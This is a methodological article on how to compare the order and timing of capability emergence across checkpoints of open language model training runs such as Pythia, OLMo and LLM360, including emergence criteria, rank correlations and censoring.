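# Order and timing of emergence when comparing training runs of different language model families

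## Order claims and timing claims about training

Given the beginning of a passage, a language model uses millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to assign a probability to every candidate for the next piece of text. The weights start out random. During pre-training, the long first phase of training, a program adjusts them to improve the model's predictions on a huge collection of text, called the corpus. During this phase the model learns, for example, to make a verb agree with its subject, copy a name from earlier in the passage, and give the capital of France. Researchers study the order in which such capabilities appear and how far into training each one appears. They ask the same questions about mechanisms, the parts of a model that perform a particular computation.

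### A training run and its checkpoints

The pieces of text are tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. A tokenizer, a separate program that the developers fix before training starts, cuts the text into tokens. Two tokenizers will generally cut the same page into different numbers of tokens. The training program scores each prediction by its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 6.9 for a probability of one in a thousand. Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, points out that the falling loss curve averages over many contexts, so it can look smooth while different things improve at different times. Researchers therefore have to test for a particular capability to learn when it appears.

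The weights do not change after every token. The program takes a batch of sequences, works out how each weight would have to move to lower the average loss on that batch, and moves all of them once. That is one update (papers also call it a step). Training progress therefore has two obvious units, with a simple conversion between them:

tokens seen = updates × sequences per batch × tokens per sequence

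*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) reports that the research group EleutherAI trained its Pythia suite of models on batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens each, or 2,097,152 tokens per update. Over 143,000 updates, that comes to 299,892,736,000 tokens, or about 300 billion.

The training program periodically saves a copy of the current weights to disk, called a checkpoint. Developers keep checkpoints so that they can restart after a crash, but each one is also a complete model, so researchers can run any test on it that works on a finished model. Scores from the same test on successive checkpoints show how a capability developed.

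### What each claim needs

Suppose someone tests the checkpoints of one run on two tasks, copying a word and doing multistep arithmetic. Two different sentences might come out of it:

- "In this run, copying appears before multistep arithmetic."
- "In this run, copying appears at 6 billion tokens."

The sentence about copying and arithmetic is an order claim, and the sentence about 6 billion tokens is a timing claim. Papers often make both kinds of claim together. Trott quotes a result of Tyler Chang and co-authors, who compared small language models with n-gram models, which predict a word from counts of short word sequences. The language models came closest to plain word frequencies around the thousandth update, and then to sequences of two, three, four and five words, in that order. The mention of the thousandth update is a timing claim, but the rest of the result is about order and doesn't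 depend on knowing when any stage occurred.

An order claim might be that a model learns to copy before it learns to do arithmetic. Supporting this requires at least one checkpoint at which the model can copy but cannot yet do the arithmetic, and preferably several, because scores fluctuate. Unlike a timing claim, an order claim requires only the sequence of the checkpoints, not the number of tokens the model had seen at each one.

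A timing claim needs a checkpoint shortly before 6 billion tokens that lacks the capability and one shortly after that has it, because the true date lies somewhere in the gap. It also needs a correct token count for both. And if the point of the date is to set it beside a date from another run, there has to be some reason to think that a token stands for the same amount of training in each. (Both kinds of claim need a criterion for "appears", such as a fixed score on the task.)

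Some published token counts contain errors. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, lists Pythia's 64th update at 67 million tokens, but multiplying updates by tokens per update gives 134 million. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) puts the finished OLMo 2 1B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), at about 2.2 trillion tokens. On Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, a model card (the documentation page that accompanies a release), 10,000 updates correspond to 21 billion tokens. *How2Everything* (2026) lists the model's last pre-training update as number 1,907,359, so the total should be near 4.0 trillion. None of Xu's results depends on the 64th update, and neither error could change an order of emergence.

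The date at which a model starts answering correctly depends partly on its readout, the final matrix that turns the model's internal state for the passage so far into a score for every token. Training has to teach both the state and the readout. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, gave the prompt "The keys to the cabinet" to the 1-billion-parameter Pythia after 1,000 training updates and took its internal state. The wrong verb, "is", scored higher than "are" when they used the readout from that point in training, but "are" scored higher when they applied the finished model's readout to the same state. They also trained small models that differed only in how fast the readout learned. The gap between what the states encoded and what the outputs expressed closed sooner when the readout learned faster, with little effect on the final loss. The lag between states and outputs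 doesn't affect a claim about which of two things emerged first if it is about equal for both, but it does if a researcher finds one by inspecting internal states and the other by grading answers.

### Why compare families, and why it is hard

A model family is a set of models that developers release together and that largely share design, tokenizer and training data. Pythia comes in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (weights), with two copies of each size. One copy learned from the Pile, a public collection of English text, and the other from a version of the Pile without near-duplicates. Within each set of eight, all sizes saw the same data in the same order and in batches of the same size. That makes comparisons of size inside Pythia fairly clean. (Only fairly: the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, falls from 0.001 in the smallest model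 to 0.00012 in the largest.)

The eight sizes of Pythia share one training recipe. If all of them learn copying before arithmetic, the cause could be something general about language models or something specific to the Pile. Comparing them with other model families might show which, but training more Pythia models would not. Training new families for this purpose costs more than many academic laboratories can afford, as Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2023) note in *LLM360*, so researchers use runs that are already public.

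Few model families have many public training checkpoints. Biderman and colleagues counted the checkpoints per model in the well-known suites of early 2023 and found 1 for GPT-2, 2 for OPT, 8 for BLOOM and 30 for GPT-Neo, against 154 for Pythia. *Amuro and Char* (2024), a study of how pre-training relates to fine-tuning, still found that only a small subset of developers released intermediate checkpoints. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) used the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 because it was, to the researchers' knowledge, the best open model under 10 billion parameters with enough checkpoints to follow its training.

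For *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) chose the OLMo 2, Olmo 3, LLM360 and Pythia families because they wanted dense checkpoints and reasonably large models. They report that the absolute time at which tasks emerge varies from model to model, while the order shows regularity. If that holds up, comparisons across families should use the order in which tasks emerge rather than the absolute time.

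Model families differ in many respects at once, which makes their training runs hard to compare. Even models grouped as one family can differ in several ways. Liu, Sun and colleagues treat Amber and Crystal, two 7-billion-parameter models from the LLM360 project, as one family that varies the data, with mostly natural language for Amber and much more code for Crystal. But in *Crystal*, Tao, Li and colleagues (2024) also describe a different normalization method, a different scheme for scaling the learning rate, and a peak learning rate of 0.012, compared with 0.0003 for Amber. Amber's developers also did not save the optimizer state, the running averages that steer each update, so every restart from a checkpoint began with that state blank.

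A confound is a difference between runs, other than the cause under study, that could produce the observed result. Confounds between the public families include the tokenizer, the corpus, its mixture, any change to that mixture during training, and the order and repetition of the data. They also include the architecture, parameter count, batch size in sequences, sequence length, learning-rate schedule (including warm-up and decay), total training length, numerical precision, and random seed, which sets the initial weights and the shuffling of the data. The spacing of the published checkpoints is another confound.

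### The main open suites

In the table below, an asterisk marks a figure reported by researchers who used the checkpoints, or calculated from their figures, rather than reported by the developer. A dash marks a value still to be filled in from the configuration files or the list of saved versions in the model's repository. M, B and T stand for million, billion and trillion.

| Suite | Tokenizer | Corpus | Tokens per update | Run length | Earliest public checkpoint |
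|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70M to 12B | GPT-NeoX | The Pile | 2.10M | 300B tokens | Update 0 |
| OLMo 1B, July 2024 release | — | Dolma, or DCLM according to Xu | about 2.1M* | 3.05T tokens* | 2B tokens* |
| OLMo 2 1B | — | — | about 2.1M | about 4.0T tokens* | Update 0 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Different from Pythia's* | OLMo-Mix-1124* | about 4M* | about 4T tokens* | 1B tokens* |
| Olmo 3 7B | — | — | — | 1,413,814 updates in the main stage* | Update 0* |
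| OLMoE 1B-7B | — | OLMoE-mix-0924 | about 4.2M | 5.03T tokens, then 100B more | 20B tokens* |
| Amber 7B | LLaMA, 32,000 entries | RefinedWeb, StarCoder, C4 and others | 4.59M | 1.26T tokens | about 3.5B tokens |
| Crystal 7B | LLaMA, extended to 32,032 entries | SlimPajama and StarCoder | 4.33M | 1.37T tokens in three phases | — |

Most of the figures for Pythia, Amber and Crystal come from the developers' papers and two model cards, LLM360's *Amber* and IFM's *CrystalCoder*. Ai2's *OLMoE 1B 7B 0924* (2024) gives the corpus and training length for OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network (about 1 billion of 7 billion parameters) for each token. The figures for Ai2's Olmo 3 come from a list of checkpoints in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026).

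Sources disagree on the entry for OLMo's corpus. Xu names DCLM, a filtered web corpus, for both OLMo 1B and OLMoE, and so treats the pair as a comparison of architectures on the same data. Ai2's own paper *OLMo* (2024) names Dolma instead, but it describes the first OLMo models and not the July 2024 release that Xu used, so it does not settle the question. If the later model was also trained on Dolma, the two models in Xu's comparison differ in data as well as architecture.

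A run's token count can also include repeated data. Four of Amber's 360 data files made the loss calculation break down, so the developers skipped them and trained on the first four files again. About 14 billion of Amber's 1.26 trillion tokens are therefore repeats.

### What the earliest checkpoint permits

Pythia's public checkpoints include the untrained model, updates 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000th update. Anything that appears in the first billion tokens therefore falls between two checkpoints whose update counts differ by at most a factor of two.

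The other suites differ in how precisely their checkpoints can date an event at 6 billion tokens. In Pythia, the event falls between the checkpoints at updates 2,000 and 3,000, or 4.2 and 6.3 billion tokens. For Amber, a developer explained in the forum thread *Inquiry on Open-Sourcing Model Checkpoints* that each data file corresponds to one checkpoint, which puts the checkpoints about 3.5 billion tokens apart. The first checkpoint presumably follows the first file, so the event falls between 3.5 and 7 billion tokens. OLMoE's public checkpoints cannot date the event because the earliest is at 20 billion tokens, by which point Pythia has twenty checkpoints.

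A good deal happens early in training. Trott and a co-author tested whether models distinguish senses of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", and found a sharp change at around 2 billion tokens in every model they tested. He et al. find that Pythia's readout reorganizes between about 1.1 and 3.4 billion tokens.

Xu's results on OLMoE show how a late first checkpoint limits both order and timing claims. Xu looked for induction heads and attention sinks. Induction heads are attention heads (components that decide which earlier tokens to draw on) that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever followed it. Attention sinks occur when attention heads place most of their attention on the first token, whatever the content. Xu dates induction heads in OLMoE to 20 billion tokens, but that is the first checkpoint, so they could have emerged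 at any point up to then. Statisticians call such an event censored. Xu acknowledges this limit for the left edge of the paper's plots.

Order is easier to establish than timing, up to a point. The share of OLMoE's heads that are sinks reaches half only by 419 billion tokens, clearly after the induction heads form. But the first few sinks, like the induction heads, are already present at 20 billion tokens, so the public checkpoints can't show whether the first sink or the first induction head came earlier. When the checkpoints from the start of a run are missing, an event from that period can't be dated, and two events from that period can't be ordered.

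Ai2 once went back to fill such a gap. After finishing OLMo 2 1B, it started again from the same initial weights and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 updates for the first 37,000. Over that stretch, the official run and the rerun share only four checkpoints, at updates 0, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000, which are 21 billion tokens apart. Ai2 warns that the two runs are not identical, because training on large clusters is not fully deterministic. Taking an early event from the rerun and a late one from the official run therefore means ordering events across two runs, even though both began from the same weights.

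## How learning curves become emergence points and rankings

A learning curve is a list of scores on one test, one for each checkpoint of a run. To conclude that two models learn in the same order, a researcher chooses a metric, scores every checkpoint, applies a criterion for emergence, records the emergence point (where the curve first meets the criterion), ranks the emergence points within each run, and compares the rankings across runs. The choice of metric and criterion can change the order of emergence as well as its timing, and the final comparison can make weak agreement look strong.

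### Choosing a metric

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) tracks one skill in small models with several metrics. The test repeats a random sequence of tokens, and the model has to use the first copy to predict the second, which is what induction heads do. One metric is the best head's attention to the correct token. Another is the rank of the correct token among the 50,257 in the vocabulary, and a third is accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct token ranks first. All of them jump at about the same point in training, but accuracy rises slightly later. If training moves the correct token from 50,257th place to second, its rank improves while accuracy stays at zero. Dating one capability by accuracy and another by attention therefore biases the comparison toward finding that the second emerged earlier.

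The number of questions also matters. In the suite that Liu and colleagues use, tasks range from 5 to 1,000 questions. A model with a true accuracy of 0.6 would score 0.8 or more by luck about a third of the time on a 5-question task, but essentially never on a 1,000-question task.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, go to the other extreme and use a single prompt for each capability. They count the capability as present once the correct token is the model's most probable continuation. That gives a sharp date, though strictly it is the date for one prompt. (They report that their findings also hold with several.)

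### Four criteria for "has emerged"

Researchers have used at least these four:

- First crossing of an absolute threshold. The event happens at the first checkpoint where the score reaches a fixed value, such as 0.8, that is the same for every model.
- Held crossing. The score has to stay above the threshold for several checkpoints in a row. Liu and colleagues require three in one of their analyses.
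- Relative threshold. The event happens at the first checkpoint where the score reaches some fraction, such as 80%, of that model's own best score on the task.
- First knot. The researcher fits three joined straight lines to the curve, for the flat start, the steep rise and the plateau. The event happens at the joint between the first two. Aoyama and colleagues date induction heads this way.

The invented accuracies below are for one model on two tasks, forming plurals and naming a country's currency.

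| Tokens seen (billions) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurals | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Currencies | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

With an absolute threshold of 0.5, plurals emerge at 50 billion tokens and currencies at 60 billion. A relative threshold of 80% reverses the order for the same curves. The required score is then 0.76 for plurals and about 0.45 for currencies, so currencies emerge at 50 billion tokens and plurals at 60 billion. Currencies also come first when ranked by first knot, at 20 billion tokens compared with 30 billion for plurals. With an absolute threshold of 0.8, currencies never emerge.

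All three answers are valid, but they mark different events, so calling each of them "when the model learned it" causes confusion. An absolute threshold marks the point where the model can do the task to a given standard. A relative threshold marks the point where the run has made most of its total improvement, and the first knot marks where that improvement starts.

Relative thresholds also cause a problem in comparisons between families because the best score depends on where the run stops. If the currency score went on to reach 0.90 by 500 billion tokens, the required score would rise to 0.72, and the emergence point would move from 50 billion tokens to much later in training. Pythia's runs are much shorter than OLMo 2's, so the same rule can mean different things for the two families.

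The other problem with relative thresholds is that a model can meet them by guessing. On a multiple-choice task with five options, a model whose accuracy peaks at 0.30 meets a 50% relative threshold at 0.15, which is below the 0.20 expected from random guessing. Liu and colleagues suspect that something like this caused the much lower agreement between models that they found with relative thresholds. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) avoids the problem by measuring progress from chance. It counts a word as learned once the model's surprisal (its loss on that word) has fallen halfway from the chance level to the lowest level it reaches. The halfway criterion has a precedent in research on children, where a word's age of acquisition is the age at which half of the children produce it.

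Absolute thresholds need the same care. Guessing scores about 0.5 on true-or-false questions, so a threshold of 0.8 is well above chance but a threshold of 0.5 is not.

Requiring a score to stay above the threshold for several checkpoints guards against a single lucky one. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) applies the strictest version of this rule, dating a fact to the first checkpoint after which its score stays above the threshold for the rest of training. A rule of three checkpoints cannot confirm anything that first appears at the last two. It also does little to correct for an unrepresentative set of questions, because every checkpoint is tested on the same set. Baherwani and colleagues instead assume that once a model gets the answer right, it will keep getting it right. They can then find the first success by binary search,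 using about 8 checkpoints instead of Pythia's 154. They checked the assumption for their tasks, but on a curve that rises, dips and rises again, the search could find the later rise instead of the first.

### Events that no checkpoint dates exactly

Any criterion can at best place an event between two consecutive checkpoints. Baherwani and colleagues record the midpoint, which for most of Pythia's run is off by at most 500 updates, or about a billion tokens. Some events happen before the first checkpoint or have not happened by the last.

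*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) includes all three cases. It tested how OLMo 2 models pick labels using examples in the prompt. At the earliest checkpoints tested, 21 billion tokens for the 1B model and 42 billion for the 7B, both models could already copy a label that occurs twice in the prompt. By 630 billion tokens, the 7B model had also begun to find a label by its class when each label occurs only once. The 1B model did not learn to do this within 4 trillion tokens.

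Neither event can be dated exactly in the 1B model, but their order is clear because copying emerged before 21 billion tokens and retrieval by class had not emerged by 4 trillion. Censoring hides the order of two events only when the intervals in which they could have occurred overlap. Pythia-1.4B scored at chance at every checkpoint, so it provided no information about order.

Two events that fall between the same pair of checkpoints are tied. Liu and colleagues sampled about 20 checkpoints per model for 91 tasks, so each checkpoint is the emergence point for more than four tasks on average. Several of the milestones Xu records in Pythia also share one checkpoint. These ties come from checkpoint spacing and are not evidence that the model learned two things at the same time.

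### Two rank correlations

A rank correlation is a single number that measures how similar two orderings are. It is 1 if they are identical, -1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The usual choices are Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ.

To compute Spearman's ρ, replace each emergence point with its rank in its own run, giving tied events the average of the ranks they occupy. Then take the ordinary (Pearson) correlation of the two lists of ranks. If there are no ties, this simplifies to

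ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of events and d is the difference between an event's two ranks.

Kendall's τ works on pairs of events. Let C be the number of pairs that both runs put in the same order, D the number they put in opposite orders, and N = n(n − 1)/2 the number of all pairs. The version called τ-b corrects for ties:

τ-b = (C − D) / √((N − T₁)(N − T₂))

T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of pairs tied in the first and the second run. Here is an invented example of six tasks and their emergence points in billions of tokens.

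| Task | Model 1 | Rank | Model 2 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 20 | 1 | 60 | 2.5 |
| Uppercasing | 40 | 2 | 60 | 2.5 |
| Plurals | 60 | 3 | 40 | 1 |
| Currencies | 400 | 4.5 | 700 | 5 |
| Translation | 400 | 4.5 | 500 | 4 |
| Arithmetic | 600 | 6 | 900 | 6 |

ρ is calculated from each rank's deviation from the mean rank of 3.5. The products of the two models' deviations add up to 13.5, and each model's squared deviations add up to 17, so ρ = 13.5/17 = 0.79. τ-b is calculated from the 15 pairs of tasks. Eleven pairs have the same order in both models, two have opposite orders (copying and plurals, uppercasing and plurals), and each model has one tie, so τ-b = (11 − 2)/√(14 × 14) = 9/14 = 0.64. The two coefficients are on different scales, so a τ-b of 0.64 does not mean worse agreement than a ρ of 0.79.

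### What the final bucket does

Tasks that a model never learns have no emergence point, so Liu and colleagues rank them all as tied for last. In a run of 1 trillion tokens, each unlearned task gets an emergence time of 1,001 billion tokens, though any number past the end of the run would give the same ranks.

The bucket can greatly raise the agreement between two models. Suppose two models both learn five tasks, and the tasks that come 1st to 5th in the first model come 4th, 1st, 3rd, 5th and 2nd in the second. The models agree on the order of five of the ten pairs, and ρ and τ-b are both 0. Now add two tasks that neither model learns, keeping the order of the learned tasks the same. Both new tasks go into the bucket in both models, and ρ rises to 0.64. With five such tasks, ρ is 0.86 and τ-b is 0.71.

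The correlation partly reflects real agreement between the models on which tasks are out of reach within the run, so it is not purely an artefact. But someone who reads "ρ = 0.86" next to "emergence order" will probably take it as agreement on the order in which tasks were learned. Reporting the correlation with and without the bucket of unlearned tasks would show how much those tasks contribute to it.

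Leaving out unlearned events also limits what a study can conclude. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) follows the largest OLMo 2 model, with 32 billion parameters, on 18 variants of tasks that ask which of two things is larger or smaller. The model's answers depend first on a heuristic based on frequency, then on position, and finally on the actual values. On some tasks it skips a phase. The researchers judge the order of two phases only where both become dominant. The order largely holds in those cases, which supports the conditional claim that if both phases happen, they usually happen in this order.

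*Logic Before Language* (2026) excludes many more tasks, basing its analysis of emergence order on 17 of 130. It describes those 17, perhaps by mistake, as the tasks "without a clean emergence point". A correlation over 17 selected tasks would not be comparable to one over all 130 with a bucket.

### Easy against hard

In the six-task example, the first three tasks are easy for both models and the last three are hard for both. Nine of the 15 pairs match an easy task with a hard one, and the models agree on all nine. Of the six pairs within the easy and hard groups, the models agree on two and disagree on two, and the remaining two are tied in one model or the other. The agreements and disagreements within the groups cancel, so the numerator of τ-b, 9, comes entirely from the easy-hard pairs, and agreement within each group is at chance level.

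A larger suite doesn't solve this problem. If 20 tasks are half easy and half hard, and the order within each half is shuffled independently for two models, ρ averages 0.75 and τ averages 0.53. With k equally large tiers of difficulty and random order inside each tier, the average ρ is close to 1 − 1/k², so three tiers give about 0.89. The mean of 0.81 that Liu and colleagues report for their main analysis lies between the values for two and three tiers. That average alone can't rule out that their tasks fall into tiers with no finer order inside them, though it doesn't show that they do.

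A significance test doesn't help either. It measures how often two unrelated orderings would produce a correlation this high, which for 20 tasks and ρ = 0.75 is roughly once in 10,000. That justifies rejecting the idea that the orderings are unrelated, but one easy tier and one hard tier of tasks are enough to make them related. *Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems Using Structural Equation Modelling* (2018) points out that a rank correlation can be statistically significant and still carry little information about how the things compared differ.

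Researchers met the same difficulty when comparing automatic scores for text-generating systems with human judgments. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) observes that a metric can raise its Kendall's τ over all pairs of systems by ordering widely separated pairs correctly, and proposes evaluating metrics on more realistic pairs. *Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction* (2024) computes correlations only among systems with neighbouring human ranks. With four systems at a time, the Pearson correlation for most metrics swung between positive and negative, while with eight it was fairly stable. Kendall's τ, which in that study used many pairwise judgments, barely changed.

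So a low correlation among neighbouring tasks can result from too little data. It supports the conclusion that two models learn those tasks in different orders only if both orders were measured well enough to compare.

### A table of event pairs

Developmental biologists compare sequences of events between species, often from a few specimens of uncertain age. One of their methods records the order of each pair of events instead of a single ranking. *Heterochrony and developmental modularity of cranial osteogenesis in lipotyphlan mammals* applies it to the order in which 22 skull bones begin to harden, which gives 231 pairs per species. Each pair is scored 0 if the first bone is earlier, 1 if the two are simultaneous and 2 if the first is later. The paper notes that a score of 1 usually reflects coarse sampling, since two bones are unlikely to start hardening at exactly the same time. *Unraveling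 the origin of Cladocera by identifying heterochrony in the developmental sequences*, a study of small crustaceans with 27 events and 351 pairs, adds a question mark for pairs with missing information.

For training runs, "before", "after" and "unresolved" are enough, since a tie between checkpoints leaves the order just as unknown as missing data does. Bootstrapping can decide which label a pair deserves:

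1. For each task, draw a new set of questions at random from the original ones, with replacement and of the same size. Use the same draw at every checkpoint.
2. Recompute the learning curves, apply the criterion and note which of the two events came first, or that they tied.
3. Repeat this a thousand times or so. Mark the pair "before" if the first event is strictly earlier in at least 95% of the repeats, "after" if it is strictly later in at least 95%, and "unresolved" otherwise.

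A task with five questions will produce many unresolved pairs, as it should. But the bootstrap accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of questions. Testing whether another random seed would produce the same order requires a second training run.

The six-task example has no questions to resample, but its ties are enough to illustrate the table:

| Pair (first task relative to second) | Model 1 | Model 2 |
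|---|---|---|
| Copying, uppercasing | before | unresolved |
| Copying, plurals | before | after |
| Uppercasing, plurals | before | after |
| Currencies, translation | unresolved | after |
| Currencies, arithmetic | before | before |
| Translation, arithmetic | before | before |
| All nine easy-hard pairs | before | before |

Thirteen pairs are resolved in both models, and the models agree on 11 of them. That figure has the same weakness as τ-b until one splits it: 9 out of 9 for the easy-hard pairs, 2 out of 4 for the rest. Unlike a correlation, though, the table makes the split easy to see and names the pairs that reverse. Censored events fit in without a bucket. A learned task comes before an unlearned one, and two unlearned tasks are unresolved. (With 91 tasks there are 4,095 pairs, so a 95% rule will let some wrong labels through.)

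### A fair contest between order and timing

An order claim is weaker than a timing claim because two runs with the same emergence times must have the same order, but abilities that emerge in the same order can still emerge at completely different times. We should therefore expect order to replicate more often. A high rank correlation alongside scattered emergence times is therefore weak evidence about which measurement is more robust, especially if the two results cover different events.

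A fair comparison of order and timing uses the same events, runs and criterion for both. It measures order by rank agreement, reported separately for close and distant pairs, and timing by how widely the logarithm of each event's emergence time varies between runs. Logarithms make sense because a delay from 1 to 2 billion tokens and one from 100 to 200 billion are both doublings. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* uses base 2 for its acquisition times, so a difference of 1 is one doubling.

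Each log emergence time then splits into three parts:

log time = typical value for the event + shift for the run + remainder

The shift for the run accounts for a model learning every task more slowly by the same factor. It changes every date but not the order, which is the advantage of comparing order. The remainder accounts for a task emerging unusually early or late in one run, and it can change both dates and order. Two tasks swap places when the earlier one's remainder exceeds the later one's by more than the usual gap between them.

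In the six-task example, model 2 is slower by a factor of about 1.5 on average, and individual tasks vary around that average by a factor of about 1.6. The easy and hard tasks are at least 6.7 times apart in model 1, too far for this variation to change their order. Neighbouring easy tasks are only 1.5 to 2 times apart, and their order differs between the models. How robust an order is therefore depends partly on which events the researcher picked. If all the events in a suite were 20 times apart, their order would stay the same under almost any disturbance, even if the dates changed substantially.

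A correlation between two runs' emergence dates does not measure how far apart the dates are. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2023) trained five models that differed only in initial weights and data shuffling. It dated when each model learned individual tokens in context, using a logarithmic scale, and found an average correlation of 0.84 between runs. If one of those models had taken ten times as long to learn everything, the correlation would still have been 0.84. If dates are raw token counts, one or two very late events can also produce most of a Pearson correlation. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) describes the same problem with outlying systems in the evaluation of generated text.

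Unlearned tasks need more care when comparing timing than when comparing order. Placing the final bucket at 1,001 or 5,000 billion tokens gives the same ranks, but the choice greatly affects the spread of log times, because the calculation treats the placeholder as an actual emergence time. Either both comparisons should use only tasks with a measured emergence time in every run, or the timing comparison needs a statistical method that accepts "later than 1,000 billion tokens" as an observation.

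Biologists use a plot that can show differences in both timing and order. *Temporal patterns of thyroid gland maturation and skin metamorphosis*, a study of a South African frog, plots the time of each developmental event in one species against its time in another, so events with the same timing lie on a 45-degree line. When two training runs are plotted this way on logarithmic axes, and one is uniformly slower than the other, all the points move off that line by the same distance. Two events happen in opposite orders in the two runs if the line joining their points slopes downwards.

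## When a change of clock preserves the order

Two training runs can develop capabilities in the same order even if no capability emerges at the same time in both. The simplest case is when one run is uniformly slower. The slower run could also start slowly and catch up later, or stall for a while in the middle. The order stays the same as long as all capabilities speed up or slow down together.

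Suppose that a single function g converts each event's date in the first run into its date in the second, and that g is strictly increasing, so a later input always gives a later output. If copying emerges at 6 billion tokens in the first run and arithmetic at 40 billion, then g(6) is smaller than g(40), so copying also comes first in the second run. The same argument works for any pair of events, whether or not g is linear.

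Within one run, updates, tokens and compute only increase, so a researcher can use any of them as the clock without changing the order of events. Loss falls over the run as a whole but fluctuates from batch to batch, so it is usable as a clock only after smoothing. Rounding each event's date to the next checkpoint can create ties but can't reverse the order of two events.

The existence of such a g between two runs is an empirical hypothesis, but a shared order is enough to confirm it. If ten events occur in the same order in both runs, with no ties, plotting their dates in one run against their dates in the other and joining the points gives an increasing function. Saying that the second run has a different clock then only restates the shared order. It becomes an explanation if g comes from somewhere else, such as a known difference in learning rate, or if researchers can fit a simple g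 to some events and use it to predict the dates of others.

Neuroscientists do something similar for brain development. *Translating time* describes a database that matches ages across species, which grew from 271 time points to 573. In *Comparing Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Across Species*, researchers plotted new data on how neuron production declines with age against the common scale of developmental events. They saw no sudden break or acceleration in any species, though marmosets and macaques differed in some ways. A comparable test for language models might fit g to the string tasks and then predict when translation emerges.

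### Shifts that affect only one event

Real runs won't differ by a clean change of clock. A more realistic description lets each event also move on its own:

t(i, r) = g_r(τ_i + δ(i, r))

Here t(i, r) is the date of event i in run r, τ_i is the event's position on a clock that all runs share, and g_r is the strictly increasing function that converts the shared clock into run r's own. (This τ is not Kendall's τ.) The shift δ(i, r) is how much later event i happens in run r than its shared position implies, and it is negative if the event happens earlier. The earlier split of log emergence times into three parts is the special case in which g_r just multiplies the shared clock by a constant.

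If the shifts have no limits, the formula fits any dates. It becomes informative if most shifts are small and g_r is simple.

Now take two events, a and b, with a earlier on the shared clock. In run r, b comes first if

τ_b + δ(b, r) < τ_a + δ(a, r)

The function g_r has dropped out, because applying a strictly increasing function to both sides doesn't change which side is larger. Rearranging gives the condition for a reversal:

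δ(a, r) − δ(b, r) > τ_b − τ_a

This is the same rule as for the remainders in the three-part split, but it now holds for any increasing clock. The gap and the difference in shifts are both b's value minus a's. For the order to reverse, the difference in shifts must have the opposite sign to the gap and be larger in magnitude. A delay that affects both events equally cancels out.

Three events at 2, 10 and 12 units illustrate the difference between stretching the clock, here using g(x) = x²/2, and delaying one event.

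| | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared clock | 2 | 10 | 12 | A, B, C |
| Stretched clock | 2 | 50 | 72 | A, B, C |
| Shared clock, B delayed by 4 | 2 | 14 | 12 | A, C, B |
| Stretched clock, B delayed by 4 | 2 | 98 | 72 | A, C, B |

Stretching moves C by 60 units but doesn't change the order. Delaying B by only 4 units puts it after C, because the gap between them was 2. The order would stay the same if A were delayed by 4 instead, since A comes 8 units before B, or if all three events were delayed by 4. Spearman's ρ between the first and third rows is 0.5, although two of the three pairs are still in the same order.

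### Ratios of dates

"Arithmetic takes five times as many tokens as copying" says more than an order and less than a pair of dates. A change of unit preserves it. If every update covers the same number of tokens, arithmetic also takes five times as many updates. A nonlinear clock does not preserve it: B is 5 times as late as A on the shared clock and 25 times as late on the stretched one. (Even a fixed delay at the start of a run spoils ratios of dates, though it leaves the gaps between dates alone.)

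Nonlinear clocks are hard to avoid in pre-training, because the learning rate usually changes during a run. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression*, argue that the sum of the learning rates of all updates so far measures progress more faithfully than the number of updates. Suppose progress depended only on that sum. One run raises its learning rate steadily from zero over its first 2,000 updates and then keeps it constant, and three events happen at updates 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000. In a run that uses the full rate throughout, the same events would happen at updates 250, 1,000 and 3,000. The order is the same in both runs, but the ratios between successive times change from 2 and 2 to 4 and 3.

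The learning-rate schedule still matters somewhat beyond its sum. Li and colleagues study kernel regression, which learns how to weight a set of fixed features. When they rewrite training in terms of accumulated learning rate, the average downhill movement of the weights no longer depends on the schedule, but the random part still does. This noise comes from using a small batch in place of all the data, and its size depends on the learning rate divided by the batch size. Two runs at the same accumulated learning rate can therefore have different noise levels. If noise hurts one capability more than another, the schedule contributes to δ as well as to g.

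### Why runs might share an order at all

So far the shared positions are an assumption. Theorists have given several reasons to expect them, mostly based on networks far simpler than a language model.

At least one change of clock is exact. *When Does Learning Renormalize?* (2025) shows that under gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small updates and no noise, multiplying the loss by a constant changes the speed of training but not the path the weights follow. Multiplying the learning rate has the same effect, so a run at half the learning rate passes through the same models in the same order but takes twice as long. The argument does not depend on the architecture.

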